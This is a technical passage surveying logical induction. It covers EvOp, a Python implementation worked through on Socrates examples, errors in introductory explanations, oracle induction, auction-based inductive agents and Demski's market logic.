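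Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose an algorithm called EvOp, which follows one forecaster at a time from a list and changes its choice as answers arrive. To compare two forecasters, it waits until they disagree by more than a set margin and records both predictions. It then ignores their further disagreements until the answer to that question arrives. Each coin therefore counts at most once, however many predictions the gamblers make about it. Similarly, the trader that learns provable patterns in logical induction holds at most one share that awaits proof. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any other, adjusted for their positions on the list, and follows the one with the best score.

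Their main theorem is that if some forecaster on the list is optimal on a subsequence of questions, then with probability 1 EvOp's error on those questions approaches that forecaster's error. To count as optimal, a forecaster must make the best possible prediction given the observations so far, and every question it predicts must eventually receive an answer. The second condition matters because EvOp's comparison of two forecasters would stop forever if it were waiting for an answer that never came.

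The assumption that the list contains an optimal forecaster is strong. If the list contains only good but imperfect forecasters, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will match the best of them. Learning can also be extremely slow. In the coin example, the first ten comparisons take more than a billion predictions, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor consider their general bounds on the time required worse than "weak".

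The theorem also assumes that outcomes are random, whereas mathematical facts are fixed. Applying it to them would require defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every efficient forecaster, which the paper leaves open. According to the paper, there is also no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A logical inductor's prices for the two do add up to 1 in the limit, and this doesn't require random outcomes or an optimal trader.

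### Defensive forecasting as a precursor

A commenter on an introductory guide to logical induction suggested mentioning defensive forecasting as the historical precursor of logical induction. This is largely right about the mechanism. In both methods, bettors commit to continuous rules before they know the price, and the forecaster then looks for prices at which the combined bet gains almost nothing. The 2005 paper also mixes many betting strategies into one, as TradingFirm does, and limits each bettor's losses by keeping accounts above zero.

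The main innovations of logical induction are its handling of unsettled bets and its inclusion of every efficiently computable trader. Its theorems about coherence and about learning ahead of proof depend on these features.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing the continuous version of defensive forecasting, which Kakade and Foster, and also Takemura and colleagues, later rediscovered. Levin's paper on tests of randomness dates from 1976. Since several researchers arrived at the idea separately, its reappearance in logical induction is only weak evidence of direct influence.

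## Working programs and teaching versions

Defensive forecasting ran on ordinary computers from the start. LIA also exists as a working program, though a far less practical one. The Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the 2016 algorithm and was released with a guide for software engineers. The programmer put simplicity before efficiency, and the whole package is a 15-kilobyte download. Its examples are small enough to work through by hand, which makes it clear how little the early prices reflect the truth.

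### Inputs and outputs

A user calls the program's update function once per day with a new trader and an observation, which is a sentence that the program treats as true from then on. The function returns that day's prices for a finite set of sentences. The program proves nothing itself, so the user's observations take the place of the deductive process.

The program's sentences are strings such as "the sky is blue", combined using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The guide describes the language as first-order logic, which also has "for every" and "there exists". The program has no classes for these, so a claim about all numbers must be entered as a single opaque string.

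Taking the next trader as an input is the main departure from the paper. LIA goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, which would make testing impractical, according to the guide. The remaining steps follow LIA. The trader supplied on day $k$ joins the supertrader with a total weight of $2^{-k}$, spread over budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on. If a user went on forever and supplied every efficiently computable trader, the prices would form a logical inductor. Any actual run includes only a few traders, so it has at most the kind of guarantee that holds for a finite class.

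The user's choice of traders and their order therefore matter a great deal. The first trader has a weight of one half and the tenth has less than a thousandth, so the guide puts the most interesting traders first. The traders also determine which sentences have prices, because the program includes only sentences that at least one trader trades or uses in a formula.

Observations affect prices only through Budgeter, the only part of the program that applies the rules of logic. MarketMaker's search uses neither observations nor those rules, so observing a sentence does not by itself move its price.

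In the example on Monastic Academy's package page, "the sky is blue" costs 1 dollar after the first update, and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. Anyone could sell a share of the first sentence, take a free share of the second, and be at least 1 dollar better off whatever colour the sky is. The second update swaps the two prices. The program rules out prices like the first pair only if the traders it has been given would together gain more than the day's tolerance from them.

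### Finding a price by hand

The guide builds trading strategies from six kinds of formula: a constant, a sum, a product, the larger of two values, a reciprocal, and the price of a sentence on a given day. Its main example orders

$$\min(1,\max(-1,\,8-10p))$$

shares of "Socrates is a man" at price $p$. This is the strategy that made prices jump back and forth in the earlier discussion of step-by-step adjustment. It buys a full share at 70 cents or less, sells a full share at 90 cents or more, and changes steadily in between.

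The formula sells above 80 cents, whereas according to the guide it buys one share below that price and nothing above it, apart from a narrow sloping region. The sales above 80 cents keep the price near that level. A trader that merely stopped buying could not gain at any price from 80 cents to 1 dollar, so MarketMaker could choose any price in that range.

The 2016 paper allows reciprocals only in the form $1/\max(1,x)$. With a plain reciprocal, a trader could order $1/p$ shares, a quantity that grows without limit as the price $p$ approaches 0 and is undefined at 0. The strategy would then not be continuous over the whole range of prices, so the proof that fair prices exist would fail.

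`find_credences` finds prices by trying lists of fractions until one passes MarketMaker's test. In the guide's example, the tolerance is 1 cent. At 79 cents the trader buys a tenth of a share and could gain 2.1 cents. At 81 cents it sells a tenth of a share and could gain 8.1 cents. Both gains exceed the tolerance, and only prices between about 79.51 and 80.12 cents pass. The program returns 4/5, which has the smallest denominator of any fraction in that range, and the trader orders nothing at that price. A search in order of denominator would reach 4/5 on the eleventh attempt, after 0, 1, one half, the thirds, the quarters and the first three fifths.

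In a full run, the code uses LIA's own tolerance, which starts at 50 cents. In one passage of the guide, it starts at 1 dollar, which doubles the total tolerance to 2 dollars. LIA satisfies the criterion with either starting value. The larger one only raises the maximum winnings of the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$, from $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars to $4\cdot 2^{k+b}$.

### A three-day run

The guide then runs the whole program for three days on sentences about Socrates. Each day it adds another trader of the same kind, which sets its orders by comparing the price of "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal" with 50 cents.

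| Day | Sentence observed | Price of "Socrates is a man" | Price of "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Socrates is mortal | 0 | 1 dollar |
| 3 | Socrates is a man | 0 | 1 dollar |

The price of "Socrates is a man" is still zero after the program has observed it. The price of the conditional sentence is also zero on the day the program observes it, then jumps to 1 dollar. This jump probably isn't learning, although it looks like it.

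The prices are consistent with traders that buy "Socrates is a man" when the conditional costs less than 50 cents and sell it when the conditional costs more. If both prices are 0 on day 1, the supertrader buys half a share for nothing, because the only trader has a weight of one half. It could gain 50 cents, which is exactly the tolerance. On day 2, two traders have a combined weight of three quarters, so at the same prices the supertrader could gain 75 cents, but the tolerance has fallen to 25 cents. Raising the price of the conditional to 1 dollar makes the traders sell instead of buy, and they can't profit from selling a share for nothing. The new prices keep the possible gain within the tolerance on both day 2 and day 3.

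If the traders were instead trading the conditional itself, the printed price of 1 dollar would fail on day 2, because they would sell three quarters of a share at that price and could gain 75 cents if the conditional were false. MarketMaker checks that case even though the program has already observed the conditional.

So the conditional seems to have reached 1 dollar because that price makes the traders sell something worthless, not because the conditional is true. The opposite prices, 1 dollar for "Socrates is a man" and 0 for the conditional, would also have passed on day 2. The traders would then buy at 1 dollar, which can't make a profit either. Which pair the program returns depends on the order of its search.

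This run is consistent with Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem that the price of a proved sentence tends to 1, because the theorem allows any prices on a finite number of days and the run has only three. But if the user supplied the same kind of trader every day, the price of "Socrates is a man" could stay at 0 forever. The theorem's proof needs a trader that buys the sentence once it has been proved, and no such trader takes part here. The third observation only ensures that the traders lose 1 dollar on each share they sell, so Budgeter gradually shuts them off, which removes sellers but doesn't add a buyer.

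The user can correct the price by supplying a trader that buys one share of "Socrates is a man" every day. Suppose it joins on day $k$, after the observation, and no other trader deals in that sentence. It cannot lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter leaves it alone and its total weight is $2^{-k}$. On day $n$ the supertrader gains $2^{-k}(1-p)$ dollars, which must not exceed the tolerance of $2^{-n}$, so

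$$p \ge 1-2^{k-n}.$$

If the trader joins on day 4, the price may still be 0 that day, but it has to be at least 50 cents on day 5, 75 cents on day 6 and 99.9 cents on day 14. The price would rise more slowly in the guide's run, because the other traders' sales could offset the purchases until those traders had lost most of their budgets.

### Is the cost "thrice-exponential"?

The guide describes the computation the program needs as "at least thrice-exponential in the number of sentences", and lists the same three sources as in LIA. For $m$ sentences with $g$ possible prices each, there are $g^m$ price lists to try and $2^m$ worlds in which to test each list. Budgeter's scaling factor also contains up to $2^m$ copies of a trader's formula, one for each plausible world.

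A trader that deals in ten unrelated sentences, using the Socrates formula for each, shows how fast the formulas grow. The Socrates formula has nine parts, counting every operation, constant and price. The trader's possible loss in each world depends on all ten orders, which makes 90 parts. There are 1,024 plausible worlds, so the scaling factor for a single trader and a single budget contains more than 92,000 parts.

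These three quantities multiply, because the program evaluates a long formula in every world for every price list. The total is roughly

$$g^m\cdot 2^m\cdot 2^m=(4g)^m.$$

With three sentences and prices in whole cents, this comes to about 66 million times the length of one trader's original formula. In complexity theory, "triply exponential" normally means stacked exponentials, as in $2^{2^{2^m}}$, which for three sentences is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. But for a fixed grid of prices, the three quantities in the guide give a single exponential with a large base.

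The grid also becomes finer as the tolerance shrinks. If $g$ doubles each day, the product on day $n$ is about $2^{m(n+2)}$. With ten sentences on day 30, the product is about $10^{96}$. If the traders introduce one new sentence a day, the exponent grows like the square of the number of days, so the product still grows more slowly than a tower of exponentials.

A better program could do much less computation. The size of an order depends on the prices but not on the world, so the program can evaluate each order once per price list and reuse the result. The two factors of $2^m$ then add instead of multiplying. Testing sentences one at a time, as described earlier, removes MarketMaker's factor of $2^m$ without changing any price. The number of price lists remains the largest factor in the amount of computation.

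Exponentials can stack because of repeated squaring, which the guide does not mention. Starting with 2 and squaring $n$ times gives $2^{2^n}$. This takes only about $n$ lines in the paper's notation, because a formula can reuse earlier definitions. A trader that multiplies its response by such a number reacts so sharply to prices that the grid may have to be comparably fine.

### What the explanations leave out

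A computable way to price sentences is easy to find, though the guide presents computability as the real point of logical induction and uncertainty about logic as a by-product. A program could search for proofs, price proved sentences at 1 dollar and refuted ones at 0, and leave everything else at 50 cents. These prices fail the criterion. If φ and ψ exclude each other and neither is ever settled, then φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" all cost 50 cents, and a trader that compares the three prices makes 50 cents every day. LIA adds a computable method that no such trader can exploit.

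The guide also says logical induction can handle "contradictory" questions. If this means contradictory observations, the claim is only vacuously true. Once the observations contradict each other, no world is plausible, so no trader can count any further gains and every sequence of prices satisfies the criterion.

Elsewhere the guide says that brute-force search finds approximately fair prices "efficiently", which can only mean that the search eventually ends. It also says that prices for a learnable pattern converge within finite time, although the theorem gives no time bound and a price need never reach 1 exactly.

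A non-technical introduction from 2021 explains the same construction with almost no formulas and no code. It simplifies the budgets by giving every trader a limit of 1 dollar, instead of running each trader with every whole-number budget, and it weights the traders by one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. This works because the full list of traders already contains scaled-down versions of each one. If a trader can lose up to 50 dollars, another program on the list places the same bets at a hundredth of the size, and it exploits the prices whenever the original does. Budgeter still has to enforce the limit, since no program can determine from a trader's code how much the trader might lose.

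With this single budget, the tenth trader can win at most 2,048 dollars, compared with 6,144 for its 1-dollar copy in LIA. The simplification would not suit the Python program, because a user who supplies ten traders does not usually supply smaller versions of each.

The introduction is less reliable on what prices mean. Traders submit orders, and the price is wherever those orders roughly cancel. The introduction instead describes the method's prediction as a weighted average of the surviving experts' predictions. Suppose the Socrates trader, which orders nothing at 80 cents, has a weight of one half, and a similar trader that orders nothing at 20 cents has a weight of one quarter. The weighted average of 80 and 20 is 60 cents, but at that price the first trader buys a full share and outweighs the second. The orders cancel at 75 cents. With equal weights, they cancel at every price from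 30 to 70 cents, and the search may return any of these.

Another passage says that the logical inductor must buy a sentence at 1 dollar once the deductive process reveals it, which would lead a reader to expect "Socrates is a man" to cost 1 dollar on day 3. The paper doesn't require anyone to buy sentences back. A revealed sentence counts as 1 dollar in the valuation of a trader's holdings, but its listed price can stay lower for any finite time.

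Some of the introduction's traders would also fail as described. Its convergence trader buys at the high points of a price swing and sells at the low points, which loses money and is presumably a slip. The trader for learning ahead of proof buys the $n$th theorem on day $n$. In the introduction's example, the proofs have 1, 10, 100, 1,000 characters and so on, and the deductive process reveals proofs of up to $n$ characters by day $n$, so by day 100 it has revealed only three. If each theorem costs 50 cents, the trader has spent 48.50 dollars on the other 97, and a world in which all 97 are false may still be plausible. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the prices. The trader in the paper avoids this by waiting for each proof before it buys again.

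The earliest of the three explanations is *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher 2017), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. It explains MarketMaker and Budgeter, but its section on TradingFirm is empty. TradingFirm is the part of the construction that extends a defence against one trader to all of them, and the entry describes it only in a short summary near the top.

Fletcher gives the formula for adjusting prices and explains clearly why Brouwer's theorem applies to it, but describes the approximate version incorrectly, saying that on day $n$ the supertrader buys only shares priced above $1-2^{-n}$ and sells only shares priced below $2^{-n}$. MarketMaker limits the supertrader's possible gain, which depends on the size of the order as well as the price. In an earlier example, the supertrader buys half a share at 75 cents on day 3. Its possible gain of 12.5 cents is within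 the tolerance, although Fletcher's condition would require a price above 87.5 cents.

The entry also says that Budgeter limits a trader's losses without affecting its possible winnings. This is true only of traders that would have stayed within their budgets anyway. For the trader in A and B described earlier, a budget of 1 dollar reduces the possible gain on the first day from 15 dollars to 3.

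### A market for training neural networks

In *Parafinitary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, Pozorski (2021) trains small neural networks that add neurons as they learn. Pozorski describes prediction markets as a way to cast these models as logical inductors.

The thesis tests groups of these networks on three artificial sets of points, each divided into two classes. Each set has 2,000 training points and 500 test points. The best group classified 89.7 percent of the test points correctly on average. The best of nine standard methods reached 93.9 percent, and logistic regression, a simple linear method, came last with 77.5 percent. These results do not involve the market, which appears only in the following chapter.

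Pozorski introduced the market because training became unstable. The correct labels are 0 and 1, but a network's output can only approach these values, so training keeps pushing the network towards larger and larger numbers. The market replaces the labels with less extreme targets. It averages the networks' outputs for a point, divides by the largest output any network has produced, and converts the result into a price, so that a ratio of one half becomes 73 cents.

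When the market reveals a point's label, it draws a new price at random on the correct side of 50 cents. If the label is 1, for example, the new price lies between 70 cents and 1 dollar if the old price was 70 cents, and between 50 cents and 1 dollar if it was 30 cents. The new price then stays fixed, and the networks train on it instead of the label.

The thesis reports the results of this scheme only in general terms. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the networks were less likely to give every point the same label, but the instability remained. Pozorski suggests that budgets might help, but leaves budgets, shares and profits to future work.

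Without these parts, the market in the thesis imitates a few features of LIA but keeps none of its guarantees. The thesis does not show that the market satisfies the logical induction criterion, or even define what a trader would win. Every network has the same influence on the price, however badly it has done. If a share in "this point has label 1" paid 1 dollar when true, as in logical induction, the market would fail this criterion, because a trader could make 20 cents a day forever if the price stayed at 80 cents after the label was known to be 1. Pozorski's contracts settle at the randomly drawn price instead. This removes the profit, but the price is then no longer a probability that the label is 1.

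### Formal versions

No other public implementation of LIA appears to exist. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have formalised the algorithm or its theorems in Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs) or a similar system.

Formalizing the case of a finite list of traders looks manageable, because the bound on winnings needs only arithmetic and a check that each day's prices pass MarketMaker's test. Brouwer's theorem is needed only to show that the search for such prices always ends. The full result also needs a formal definition of polynomial-time programs and a proof that LIA's list contains every efficiently computable trader. A formal version would guard against errors like those in the explanations above, but it would not make the algorithm faster.

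## Rebuilding the algorithm from different parts

The Python program copies LIA part by part, so it needs as much computation. Other researchers have replaced parts of LIA, including the price search, the form of the bets, the rules of logic and even the sentences.

### Letting an oracle set the prices

In 2018 a researcher who writes as Diffractor rebuilt LIA around a reflective oracle and called the result bounded oracle induction. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a probability $p$, the oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

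The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow a random answer. The proof that such oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which generalises the theorem by Brouwer that MarketMaker relies on.

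A bounded reflective oracle only has to be right about programs that stay within a time limit and ask only about other programs within that limit. It can give any answer about the rest.

Oracle induction describes a world as a string of bits, one for the truth value of each basic sentence. Each day it defines a way of drawing a world at random, and the price of a sentence is the probability that the drawn world makes it true. To draw a world, the method first picks a trader's program at random, favouring short ones, and picks a budget of $b$ dollars with probability $2^{-b}$. The trader outputs a condition such as "φ or ψ". The method then draws a world from its own distribution for that day, restricted to the worlds that meet the condition. On day $n$ it skips these steps with probability $2^{-(n+3)}$ and sets every bit by a coin toss, so no world has a probability of zero.

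The day's distribution therefore appears in its own definition. Suppose that, by weight, 30 percent of the traders choose the condition φ, 20 percent choose "not φ", and 50 percent set no condition and so copy the market. If we ignore the coin tosses, the price $p$ of φ must satisfy $p=0.3+0.5p$, which gives 60 cents. The oracle finds such solutions by answering questions about the program that draws the worlds.

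Because the prices come from a distribution over worlds, they are consistent with "and", "or" and "not" every day, whereas LIA's prices are only in the limit. Apart from the coin tosses and rounding, the market's distribution is also a weighted average of the traders' distributions. Traders don't need continuous strategies. A trader may buy φ whenever the oracle reports a price above 50 cents and sell it otherwise, because the oracle can randomise its answer when the price is exactly 50 cents.

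### Bets as probability distributions

In oracle induction, a trader spreads 1 dollar over the possible worlds each day. If it puts $T(x)$ dollars on world $x$, and the market gives that world probability $P(x)$, the trader receives $T(x)/P(x)$ dollars if $x$ is the true world. After $n$ days its winnings in world $x$ are

$$-n+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T_i(x)}{P_i(x)} .$$

A trader that sets the condition B divides its dollar among the worlds where B is true, in proportion to their market probabilities. Suppose B has a probability of 0.25 and is true in just two worlds, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. The trader puts 80 cents on the first world and 20 cents on the second. In either world it receives 4 dollars, since $0.80/0.20$ and $0.20/0.05$ are both 4. If B is false, it loses its dollar. Buying four shares of B at 25 cents each has the same result. In general, setting the condition B is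 the same as buying $1/P(\text{B})$ shares of B.

To buy only one share, the trader sets the condition B with probability 0.25 and otherwise copies the market, which always returns exactly the stake. To sell one share, it sets the condition "not B" with probability 0.75. It then gains 25 cents if B is false and loses 75 cents if B is true, as if it had sold a share at 25 cents.

A daily stake of 1 dollar rules out some of LIA's trades. To translate a trade from LIA, the trader needs enough money to cover the case where everything it bought is worthless and everything it sold pays out, even if logic excludes that case. The earlier trader, which buys "φ or ψ" at 60 cents and sells the mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ at 30 and 40 cents, would need 1.90 dollars. With 1 dollar, its guaranteed profit is 5.3 cents a day instead of 10.

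There is a cheaper way to place this bet. In an oracle market, those three prices imply that "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, even though the deductive process has ruled it out. A trader that bets one dollar on the condition "not both" gets back $1/0.9$ dollars, a sure gain of 11 cents. Either trader can repeat its bet every day, because the limit applies to each day separately.

A trader's bet need not match its beliefs. Suppose φ costs 60 cents and a trader thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being true. If the trader splits its dollar 70 to 30 between φ and "not φ", it expects to receive 1.04 dollars. If it puts the whole dollar on φ, it expects 1.17 dollars. Betting the whole dollar shows that the trader considers φ underpriced, but not by how much.

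### What oracle induction guarantees

Diffractor's *Oracle Induction Proofs* (2018) shows that no trader that runs within the time limit can exploit the prices. The argument follows LIA's. The market's distribution nearly equals the average of the traders' distributions, so the supertrader gets back almost exactly what it stakes in every world. It gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and so at most 1 dollar in total.

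The budget check is simpler than LIA's. It stops a trader once its losses are close to its budget, rather than scaling down its trades. A trader with a budget of $b$ dollars can pass the check and then lose another dollar, but its total loss never exceeds $b+\tfrac14$ dollars. With these numbers, a trader that the method picks with probability $2^{-k}$ can gain at most $3.25\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars, compared with $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ for trader $k$ in LIA.

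To find a trader's worst world, the method picks a past day and a world at random, tests whether the trader was over budget there, and asks the oracle whether this test can ever come out positive. Checking 50 random worlds for excessive losses, as in the earlier example, usually misses a single bad one, but the oracle detects it because it can distinguish a probability of $2^{-100}$ from zero.

Almost all the traders in the 2016 paper's proofs stay within the daily loss limit, but two need to be adapted. The first is used to prove that prices are right on average in a sequence where each sentence is settled before the next is priced. The second is used to prove that prices conditional on an extra assumption also form a logical inductor. Diffractor conjectures that suitable versions of both traders exist, in which case an oracle inductor would have all the properties proved for logical inductors.

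The other conjecture is that neither kind of inductor always satisfies the other's criterion, so some fast trader in LIA's sense would exploit some oracle inductor, and some fast oracle trader would exploit some logical inductor. This is plausible because an oracle trader can randomise over more conditions than a LIA trader has time to write down, while a LIA trader can risk more than 1 dollar a day. Diffractor left both conjectures open, but if both are true, a method can have every property on the 2016 list without being a logical inductor.

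### What the oracle costs

The method is fast if it has the oracle. If the market covers 100 basic sentences on day 10, the method uses 134 rounds of binary search for each probability. Drawing one world takes up to about 27,000 questions to the oracle, whereas listing all the worlds would take about $10^{30}$ steps. If traders can take up to about $n^2$ steps on day $n$ and the market covers about $2n$ sentences, drawing a world takes on the order of $n^3$ steps.

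But the oracle has to be right about programs that run for on the order of $n^5$ steps, and nobody knows how to build one that answers quickly. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that a single question to the oracle can solve the satisfiability problem, which is the problem behind Budgeter's check of plausible worlds. To find out whether any assignment makes a formula true, a program can ask whether a random assignment has more than a negligible chance of doing so.

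The oracle also seems able to do any computation that fits in a limited amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long. One program performs a few steps, then asks the oracle what a second program would output if it continued from the current contents of the memory. The second does the same with a third, and so on, so no single program has to run for long. A commenter on the post found this proof unclear. The commenter also found the proof that bounded oracles exist not quite rigorous, but expected it to work out.

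These oracles are computable because only finitely many questions fit within the limits, so a program could search for consistent answers to all of them. But there are more than $2^{1000}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the answers about them have to be consistent with one another. MarketMaker's search has one unknown per sentence. Oracle induction replaces it with a much larger search that isn't counted in oracle induction's running time, so it makes a logical market simpler to describe but not faster to run.

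### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues define a boundedly rational inductive agent by two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, and it may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts higher rewards only if that hypothesis has failed in tests. They construct such an agent with an auction, and it doesn't need an oracle or a fixed point.

Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each round it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. All active hypotheses also receive a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$, starting in round $i+1$.

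Suppose the first hypothesis always promises 0.5 and delivers it, while the second promises 1 and delivers nothing. Whenever the first wins, it pays 0.5 and gets it back. The second has to save up more than 0.5 from its allowance to win, and then loses everything it saved. It wins only six times in the first million rounds, including rounds 20, 145 and 1,069. The agent never stops testing it, but the tests become so rare that they barely reduce its average reward.

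The allowances also limit how much the agent can overestimate. Total bids exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance, because no account falls below zero. Over a million rounds, the allowances add up to less than 24, so the average estimate is at most 0.000024 above the average reward.

The agent needs no fixed point because hypotheses submit plain numbers as bids. No bid depends on the winning bid, so LIA's circularity between orders and prices doesn't arise. The agent only has to find the largest number on a finite list, and nothing has to be continuous.

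If every hypothesis takes at most some multiple of $g(n)$ steps in round $n$, the agent can run in about $g(n)\,q(n)$ steps, where $q$ may grow as slowly as the designer likes. The designer keeps $q$ small by admitting new hypotheses slowly. If one joins whenever the round number gains a digit, only seven are active in round one million. But a useful hypothesis far down the list is then admitted very late, as in LIA.

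The factor $q$ can't be removed altogether. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. As long as the agent keeps facing choices with more than one option and estimating rewards below 1, this hypothesis would outbid it again and again without ever being tested, which violates the criterion.

### Choices without beliefs

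This agent can handle choices whose payoffs depend on its own behaviour. In one example, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent chooses the first and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to take the first option almost every time and to expect 0.5. It could be said to have a regret of 0.5 in each of those rounds, because the second option would have paid 1. This regret doesn't count under the criterion, which depends only on the rewards the agent receives.

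Oesterheld and colleagues argue that low regret can be the wrong goal. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, and option 2 pays $\tfrac p4$ more. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, while one that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 despite a regret of 0.25.

The criterion leaves an agent a lot of freedom in how it tests hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents can both meet it and still cooperate almost all the time in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each agent gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. When a hypothesis recommends defection, the agents they construct test it only in occasional, unpredictable rounds in which the other agent also defects. Defection then earns 0.25, so a hypothesis that promised 0.9 fails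 the test, though it would have earned 1 against a cooperator. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but not that the auction would produce them.

This agent lacks most of what makes a logical inductor useful. It assigns no probabilities to sentences, and it gets each reward before the next round, so it doesn't face bets that may never settle. A user could learn something about its beliefs by offering it a choice between a share of φ and a fixed payment, but no theorem guarantees that its answers about φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" are consistent with each other.

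The agent does learn to take a riskless profit offered as a single option. If a fast hypothesis can recognise an option that is sure to pay at least 0.10, the agent's average reward is at least 0.10 in the long run. Whoever sets the choices, not the agent, has to combine three bets into such an option.

Oesterheld and colleagues list coherence as an open question. They also conjecture that an agent built from a logical inductor could meet their criterion if it sometimes chose at random. An agent that simply takes the action with the best expected result according to the inductor fails because it is hard to judge actions that the agent doesn't take.

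### Replacing truth tables with exchange rules

Both LIA and oracle induction assume classical logic when they determine which worlds are plausible. Abram Demski, who co-wrote the theory of bounded rational agents, objects in *Market Logic I* (2025) that logical induction therefore gives no independent reason to use classical logic. Demski instead asks which logic a market would follow if nobody built one in.

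*Logical Share Splitting* starts from the earlier idea of exchange rules, such as trading a share of φ and a share of "not φ" for 1 dollar. It uses a rule that covers "and" and "or" together. A trader may exchange one share each of φ and ψ for one share each of "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ", or the reverse. Both pairs are worth 2 dollars if φ and ψ are both true, 1 dollar if only one is, and nothing if neither is. Suppose φ costs 30 cents, ψ 40 cents, "φ and ψ" 5 cents and "φ or ψ" 60 cents. A trader can buy the last two for 65 cents, exchange them for φ and ψ, and sell those for 70 cents.

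With such rules, the market maker doesn't have to list any worlds. Traders must find the profitable exchanges instead, which can be just as hard. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, links the search for riskless profits to a version of the maximum satisfiability problem, the problem of finding how many formulas from a list can be true at once. For example, at most two of φ, ψ and "not both φ and ψ" can be true, so a trader that sells one share of each for a total of $2.05 is guaranteed to make at least 5 cents. Such a profit is easy to find with three short formulas, but no known method is always fast for long lists.

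Removing a rule changes the logic. Under the splitting rule, a share of φ and a share of "not φ" become a worthless share of "φ and not φ" and a share of "φ or not φ". In classical logic, the second is always true, so its owner can redeem it for 1 dollar. Intuitionistic logic accepts an "or" statement only with a proof of one side, so the owner can't redeem the share without one. The prices of φ and "not φ" can then add up to less than 1 dollar. If traders know that neither sentence has a proof, both prices should be zero, whereas in LIA they always add up to 1 in the limit.

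*Logical Share Splitting* proposes using an intuitionistic market to pay for proofs. Suppose somebody wants to know whether φ is true and sells paired shares of φ and "not φ" for 80 cents a pair. In a classical market, buyers can exchange each pair for 1 dollar without proving anything. In an intuitionistic market, they have to prove or refute φ to earn the 20-cent profit. The price of φ then measures the chance that φ will be proved instead of the chance that it is true.

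According to *Market Logic I*, Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out an intuitionistic version of logical induction. Its prices become ordinary probabilities if one also assumes that "φ or not φ" is true.

### The logic of a market in arbitrary goods

Demski's own market trades in goods that can be worth any amount from 0 to 1 dollar and need not be sentences. The $n$th trader joins on day $n$ with $2^{-(n+1)}$ dollars and may never owe more than it could pay if prices moved against it. A trader may switch abruptly from buying to selling at some price, as long as it accepts any order between the two at that exact price. The market has no deductive process. Unlimited money behind one price has the same effect as a proof, because no other trader can move that price.

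*Market Logic II* (2025) then derives logic from the contracts the market maker can offer without risk. If the market maker can always safely give G in exchange for H, then G implies H, because G is never worth more than H. A contract that pays 1 dollar minus the price of G serves as "not G", and negating twice gives back G.

"And" and "or" each come in two forms. The first "or" pays the price of whichever of two goods is worth more, and the first "and" pays the price of whichever is worth less. If G costs 30 cents and "not G" costs 70, "G or not G" is worth 70 cents and "G and not G" is worth 30. The second "or" pays the sum of the two prices, up to 1 dollar, and the second "and" pays any amount by which the sum exceeds 1 dollar. With the second pair, "G or not G" is always worth 1 dollar and "G and not G" is always worth nothing, but "G or G" is worth 60 cents when G is worth 30. These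 are the rules of Łukasiewicz logic, a system with degrees of truth.

The two forms give the lowest and highest prices that probability theory allows. If φ costs 30 cents and ψ costs 40, a coherent price for "φ or ψ" can be anywhere from 40 to 70 cents, depending on the probability that both are true. Demski's first "or" gives 40 and the second gives 70. A logical inductor can learn where in that range the price belongs, but a contract redeemed at today's prices doesn't reflect how φ and ψ are related. This matters less if both goods will eventually settle at 0 or 1 dollar, because the owner can then wait and redeem the contract for 1 dollar if either is true, as in classical logic.

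Demski believes that combinations of these contracts can approximate any contract of the kind considered, but gives no proof. This would require fractional shares, which Demski allows. If all goods are worth 0 or 1 dollar, "not" and both forms of "and" and "or" can only produce contracts worth 0 or 1 dollar, so none could pay a fixed 4 cents.

Neither post defines an algorithm or proves that traders can't exploit the prices. Demski's later post *Informality* departs further from LIA by treating the goods as strings of symbols with no known grammar. If traders freely exchange strings that contain "2 + 2" for the same strings with "4" in its place, the market treats the two as synonyms. Such patterns would have to replace the logical rules that LIA receives from its designer. Demski calls the idea "incredibly sketchy". A commenter objects that degrees of truth miss an important part of vagueness,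 because the meaning of a vague sentence changes with context.

### Traders that buy shares in one another

A short online proposal removes sentences from the market. The only things for sale are shares in the traders, which are programs that run one step at a time. Trader $i$'s starting cash falls exponentially with $i$. If a program halts, its shareholders divide its cash, and if it never halts, they get nothing.

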